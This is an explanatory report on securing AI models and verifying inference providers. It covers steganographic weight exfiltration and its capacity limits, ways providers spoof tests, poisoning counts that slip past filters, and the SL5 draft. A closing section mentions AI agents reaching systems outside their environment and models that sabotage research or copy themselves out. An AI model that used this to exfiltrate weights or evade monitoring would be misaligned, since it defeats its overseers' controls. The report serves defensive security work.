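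These tests can also help honest providers find faults in their own systems. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a bug in its serving software had degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected it.

### Hiding stolen weights in ordinary answers

AI developers can use the same test to protect their models' weights. Suppose an intruder controls an inference server that can send data out only in its answers to customers. The intruder could choose words in those answers that secretly encode the weights, while an accomplice posing as a customer collects the answers. Hiding a message in innocent-looking text is called steganography.

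If the seed fixes nearly every word, the intruder has few words left to choose. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, turn this into a limit on how much data can leave unnoticed. If the checker would accept any of |Aₜ| tokens at position t, the whole answer can carry at most

log₂|A₁| + log₂|A₂| + log₂|A₃| + ... bits.

A position with n acceptable tokens can carry log₂ n bits, so a position with one carries 0 bits and a position with two carries 1 bit. In the experiments, rounding left more than one acceptable token at only about 2% of positions. If each of those positions had two, an answer would carry about 0.02 bits per token on average. An intruder free to pick from 131,072 tokens could send 17 bits per token.

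In practice the checker has to accept more than the bare minimum, or it would keep raising false alarms. For the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the researchers cut the usable capacity to less than 0.5% of the original. The time needed to steal a model of size W through daily traffic D, of which a fraction f can carry hidden data, is

time = W ÷ (f × D).

If a service sends out 1,000 gigabytes of text a day without checks, f could be as high as 1, and an intruder could steal a 1,000-gigabyte model in one day. With f at 0.5%, the intruder would get 5 gigabytes a day and need 200 days. If the service sent out 100 gigabytes of text a day, the theft would take about five and a half years at the same f.

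At 5 gigabytes a day, a smaller model of 140 gigabytes would take only 28 days to send. An intruder could also shorten the transfer by quantizing the weights first. If the 1,000-gigabyte model used 16 bits per weight, a 4-bit copy would take 50 days instead of 200. The copy would be less accurate, but the intruder might accept that.

Rinberg and colleagues give the false-alarm rate as below 1% in one place and as 0.01% in another. Even if only 0.01% of tokens triggered false alarms, about one in 20 legitimate 500-token answers would contain one, so a security team would have to look for patterns instead of investigating every alarm.

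The limit also assumes that the intruder does not control the checking server, cannot alter the logs and does not know which answers the operator will check. The intruder must also have no other way to send data out, such as encoding it in the delays between answers. The 2% figure comes from ordinary prompts, but an accomplice could look for prompts that allow more choice of words in the answer.

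### Cryptographic proofs

In principle, a provider could prove that it ran the right model without revealing the weights. It would first publish a commitment, a short value that ties the provider to one set of weights, and then attach a mathematical proof to each answer. The customer could check the proof without re-running the model or trusting the provider's hardware. TEE.fail showed that a machine's owner could forge hardware attestation, and this method would avoid that weakness.

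These proofs, called zero-knowledge proofs, are still far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. A 500-token answer would take

500 × 2,646 seconds ≈ 15 days.

An earlier system, zkLLM, needed 803 seconds to prove each step of a 13-billion-parameter model, plus 986 seconds to prepare the commitment. Newer systems may be faster, but they would need to be several orders of magnitude faster than zkLLM for the insurer to use them for its claims assistant.

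### How a provider could still pass

A provider that recognises a test can answer it with the right model and serve everyone else a cheaper one. Repeating the same one-word question 15 times looks suspicious, and Bruckner's questions are public. He suggests rewording them and mixing them with ordinary traffic, but he has not yet tested whether rewording changes the fingerprints. API-TAIL is harder to recognise because it sends each ordinary question only once.

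Testers can use Token-DiFR without a seed by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model always choose its highest-scoring token. But most customers don't use that setting, so a dishonest provider could serve the right model only at temperature zero.

Providers can also fake the evidence. Mei and colleagues cite research showing that a provider can spoof fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues defeated a simple test that measured only how surprising the answers were on average. They adjusted the temperature of a quantized model until its average matched the original's. Token-DiFR still detected the quantized model, because the seed fixes individual words as well as the average.

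Closed weights are a bigger obstacle for most customers. API-TAIL and Token-DiFR need a copy of the model, so a customer can't use them to check GPT-5 or Claude. For those models, outsiders can only compare a reseller's answers with those from the official API, or compare the official API's new answers with its old ones to see whether the developer has changed the model.

Legitimate differences in how providers run a model make the results harder to interpret. One provider that openly adds its own instructions to every prompt failed API-TAIL in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. When Mei and colleagues left out the settings that discourage a model from repeating itself, the method wrongly flagged the model developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits. Karvonen and colleagues found that running a model's unaltered weights in different serving software changed its answers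 about as much as lowering the precision of its KV cache did. Whether such a change counts as cheating depends on what the provider promised.

Re-running an answer costs less than generating it, because the tester already has the full text and the model can process it all at once. This is typically three to five times faster than writing it word by word. Checking 1% of all answers would therefore add only about 0.2% to 0.3% to the computing bill. However, the tester needs hardware that can run the model, which is a serious expense for a small customer testing a large model.

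If the insurer rents an open-weight model, its contract should state the exact version and precision and require the provider to accept a seed with each request. The insurer can then re-run a random sample of its real requests and compare the answers, and the provider can't tell which requests will be checked. If the insurer wants a closed model, buying from the developer or an authorised cloud company is safer than testing a reseller, because a reseller can switch models after passing a test.

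## The SL5 standard and official guidance on securing AI systems

An insurer that buys directly from the developer is less likely to get a substitute model, but it then depends on how well the developer guards the real one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, proposed a scale of five security levels for judging this. Each level, from SL1 to SL5, describes the attackers that a system should be able to stop.

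### Five levels of attacker

The table summarises RAND's definitions, which *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints in full. The figures are upper limits for a single operation.

| Level | Attackers | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---:|
| SL1 | One person with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 |
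| SL3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources | Months | $1 million |
| SL4 | 100 specialists with a state's resources | A year | $10 million |
| SL5 | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion |

RAND listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights and asked experts how feasible each would be for each kind of attacker. It then assigned protective measures to the security levels. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it, and the number of independent layers of security rises from two at SL3 to eight at SL5. The scale covers only theft of the weights, so a high level doesn't rule out tampering with the model.

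An attacker's budget is only a rough guide to the danger it poses. RAND points out that a state can reuse tools it has already paid for, and an attacker who already has access may not need money. The group that reportedly reached Claude Mythos Preview needed few tools and little money because one member already had a contractor's login. SL2 does not cover insiders, so a disgruntled employee could still steal the model weights of a company that fully met it.

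The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Most such operations never become public, so the disagreement is hard to settle with evidence, and the two highest levels are based on informed judgement rather than tested results.

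### A draft standard for the highest level

In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a developer would have to start building now to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025. Contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, though they don't necessarily endorse all of it.

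The SL5 standard is a preliminary draft, version 0.1, dated March 2026, and has no legal force. It covers only measures that take years to arrange, in areas such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. It is an overlay, a set of additions to NIST's general catalogue of security controls. It is mainly for developers whose models can almost carry out AI research by themselves.

| Area | Main requirements |
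|---|---|
| Hardware sourcing | An inventory of suppliers, matching rules for subcontractors, and physical inspection of critical parts |
| Network | No outside connections, and two encryption devices from different makers on each link between sites |
| Staff | Five levels of vetting, with unescorted entry only for the highest |
| Weights | Isolated "weight enclaves" that run only approved, signed code, with a physical limit on outgoing data |
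| Incoming data | A separate holding area where the developer screens everything from outside |

The SL5 standard requires buildings that house the protected models to follow US rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. Racks containing the models also need metal shielding that weakens radio signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power, because a spy could otherwise extract information from a computer's stray emissions. The standard leaves open whether full shielding is necessary.

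The chip requirements go beyond what customers can buy. Thiergart and colleagues want an accelerator to control access to its own memory, so that an attacker who takes over the host computer still can't read that memory. With Nvidia's Blackwell chips, this protection depends on a TEE in the host's main processor, the part that TEE.fail attacked. The standard also requires protection against physical tampering, which Nvidia excludes from its threat model.

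An attacker might also combine several permitted operations into a sequence that leaks data. Signing each operation doesn't prevent this, so the chip would also have to check the sequence, or run only larger blocks of code that somebody has verified as a whole. Chip makers have to plan such features years ahead, and it is unclear whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time.

A buyer can test some of these features on a sample of chips before accepting a delivery, by checking that the host cannot read the protected memory and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. As with the H20, the developer would still have to trust any firmware the manufacturer had signed.

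### How an assessor could test three requirements

Thiergart and colleagues give no cost figures, but simple arithmetic shows what some of the requirements would involve.

The limit on outgoing data is the easiest to test. Hardware at the edge of the enclave restricts how many bytes can leave each second, so an intruder who controls all the software inside still can't send the weights out quickly. If the weights have size W and the developer wants a theft to take at least time T, the limit is

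r = W ÷ T.

If the weights take up 1,000 gigabytes and copying them out must take at least a year, the limit is about 2.7 gigabytes a day, or 32 kilobytes per second. An assessor could put a file of random data in the enclave, give testers full administrator rights, and let them try to send it out by every route at once. The combined rate should stay below the limit, and nobody should be able to raise the limit through software.

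This limit would make it hard to train one model across several sites. Enclaves in different buildings can't connect directly, so larger transfers have to travel on encrypted disks. The paper suggests exchanging training updates by disk once a day, but calls the idea speculative. It leaves open what the limit should be and whether any long-distance link could be secure enough against attack by a state.

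The limit also does not protect small secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some of the most valuable training techniques could leak in an overheard phone call.

The rules on staff access are harder to test. Anyone entering the protected area alone needs the highest clearance, two authorised people must always be present, and any operation on the weights needs two approvals. A tester could try to enter with one person's credentials, or ask one employee to copy the weights without a colleague's approval. The assessor should also check that no single account can turn off the approval rule, because the attacker got past LiteLLM's rule that way in October. Splitting a cryptographic key between two people avoids this problem, because neither half works without the other.

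Keeping two people in one room around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week (2 × 168), or more than eight full-time employees before allowing for holidays and sickness. The vetting also intrudes on privacy, with a long background questionnaire, continuous monitoring and repeat checks every 13 to 18 months. The SL5 standard questions whether a private company can vet people well enough to keep out a foreign state's agents without government help. It also leaves open how to screen foreign citizens and how much monitoring the laws of states such as California allow.

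Screening incoming data is the weakest of the three. All outside data waits in the holding area while software checks it for poisoned training examples and text designed to manipulate a model. An assessor could plant known attacks and count how many get through, but that wouldn't show how the software handles a new kind of attack.

If the software catches 99% of poisoned documents, an attacker would have to submit about 25,000 to get 250 past it, the number that was enough to plant a backdoor in the largest published test. That many attempts might alert the developer, but they would be a small share of the billions of pages in a large training set.

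Reviewing false alarms would add to the cost. If a developer took in 10 million documents a day and the software wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, people would have 10,000 documents to review each day. At five minutes each, that would take more than 100 reviewers working eight-hour days. The draft lets developers review only a sample of flagged data, although its overview implies that people review everything. Thiergart and colleagues admit that today's detection methods are not good enough against sophisticated attackers and that this requirement depends on a research breakthrough.

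### When the insider is an AI agent

Reports on the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face describe AI agents reaching systems outside the environment where they were supposed to work. The SL5 draft classes a model that sabotages research or tries to copy itself out as an insider threat. Some of its defences, such as limits on outgoing data, would work on both people and models, but background checks and interviews would work only on people. When models design and run experiments, the draft confines that work to restricted machines outside the weight enclaves, but it leaves measures aimed specifically at misbehaving models to a later version.

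### Whether SL5 allows useful work

RAND's experts argued most about the measures that would slow people down. For example, some wanted to cut the number of employees with access to the weights to a few dozen at most, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the top two levels of protection for research secrets to change how organisations operate, partly by restricting researchers' travel and communication.

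The SL5 draft is meant to confine the inconvenience for researchers to the enclaves, where they can't write and run code interactively because every program must first pass tests and be signed. They can experiment more freely elsewhere on the protected network. This seems workable for research that only needs a model's answers, but much less so for research that involves studying or retraining the model itself. Nobody has yet shown a research group working at full speed under these rules.

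An output limit protects the weights less well when a model serves the public. If 10 million people each receive 2,000 tokens a day, at about four bytes per token, the answers amount to 80 gigabytes a day. An intruder who could use all that capacity would extract 1,000 gigabytes of weights in less than two weeks, so a limit high enough for the service would no longer protect the weights for a year.

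Spreading the service over 30 enclaves would bring each one back under the 2.7-gigabyte limit. But the enclaves would run identical software and so would probably share the same flaws, and an intruder who broke into all 30 could take a different part of the weights from each. Checking answers by re-running them with a known seed could help more. If it left only 0.5% of the traffic usable for hidden data, the theft would take almost seven years. This assumes that the intruder doesn't also control the checking system.

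RAND's experts had already disagreed about limits on output. Some considered them a very useful defence that would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and very harmful to that work. The calculation suggests that who is right depends largely on the number of users.

Thiergart and colleagues avoid this problem by excluding public services from the protected network. A developer that also sold access to the same model would need a copy of the weights outside that network, and RAND warns that a less secure copy can undo the protection of a well-guarded one. The draft therefore best suits a model that the developer uses only internally. It offers little to the insurer, whose supplier has to answer requests from the internet.

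Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to make SL5 protection available if the United States decides it needs it. This is a reasonable aim, since special buildings and chips would take too long to build once a crisis had begun. However, preparing for SL5 does not show that it would work.

### Keeping the weights inside a sealed device

Locking a model's weights in special hardware could make it safer to offer the model to the public. Banks already protect cryptographic keys this way, in a device called a hardware security module. A program sends the module a message and gets back a signature, but can't retrieve the key. A similar device for AI would accept a prompt and return an answer without releasing the weights. In 2024, RAND recommended developing such a device.

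For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts what the field should work on. Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof module for weights ranked eighth. They want somebody to design and build this module, which developers cannot currently buy.

A sealed device for protecting a large AI model would be much harder to make than the kind banks use to protect cryptographic keys. A key may be only 32 bytes long, while a large model can take up terabytes and needs many accelerators working together. The device would have to contain all the accelerators or protect every connection between them. It also wouldn't stop customers from training another model on the protected model's answers.

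The ranking may be biased. Three of the authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing and audits to AI developers, and the experts ranked audit methods seventh. The authors disclose this affiliation, and RAND had independent reviewers check whether it had influenced the recommendations.

### What an outside auditor can confirm

The insurer can't inspect its supplier's data centre, so it would have to rely on an auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, for how confident an auditor can be in a finding. These are separate from RAND's security levels, so an auditor might conclude with only AAL-1 confidence that a company meets SL3.

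AAL-1 is the best current practice, in which the auditor still relies heavily on information from the company. At AAL-2 the auditor sees more confidential material and examines the company as a whole, including its security and its internal use of models. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At AAL-4 the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

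The paper also proposes that audit findings should expire when the facts behind them change. This matters because a company can replace its model or serving software the day after an audit. Some checks would run continuously, and a new release or a serious incident would trigger another review.

Developers have published little that would let a customer place them on RAND's scale. Some describe the attackers they plan for. In May 2025 Anthropic announced protections against criminal groups and most insiders, but excluded sophisticated insiders and states that specifically target the company. The announcement describes Anthropic's aims and is not an independent finding that the protections work.

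A standard and an auditor may not be enough. RAND studied how governments enforce security rules in sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and found that a successful system needs capable leadership, clear requirements, checks on compliance and a means of enforcement. The SL5 draft supplies only some of the requirements. It leaves the company's own security chief to approve a building as secure, though the draft questions whether that gives meaningful assurance.

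### What ordinary operators have to do

Official advice for companies like the insurer is far less demanding. The supply-chain guidance from NCSC-NZ and its partner agencies recommends measures such as hash checks and signed firmware. It assumes that the operator will keep buying parts from outside suppliers and connecting them to networks.

NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile, published in December 2025, applies the institute's general cybersecurity framework to AI. NIST has also begun writing AI overlays for the catalogue that the SL5 draft uses. The overlays cover more common systems, such as chat assistants and agents. These documents help operators choose and organise their defences, but they are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

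Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The article doesn't specify which security level is adequate.

Article 15 will require high-risk AI systems to resist attacks such as data poisoning. The EU has postponed this requirement until December 2027 for systems on its list of high-risk uses, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The list includes pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance, so the insurer's pricing model may fall under Article 15 even if its claims assistant doesn't.

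The Cyber Resilience Act is an EU law that applies to companies selling products with digital components, including commercial software. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product has had to warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72. Most of the Act's other duties begin in December 2027. If the insurer buys its gateway from a vendor, the vendor must also inform affected users. The Act doesn't set a deadline in hours for that, but the insurer can put one in the contract.
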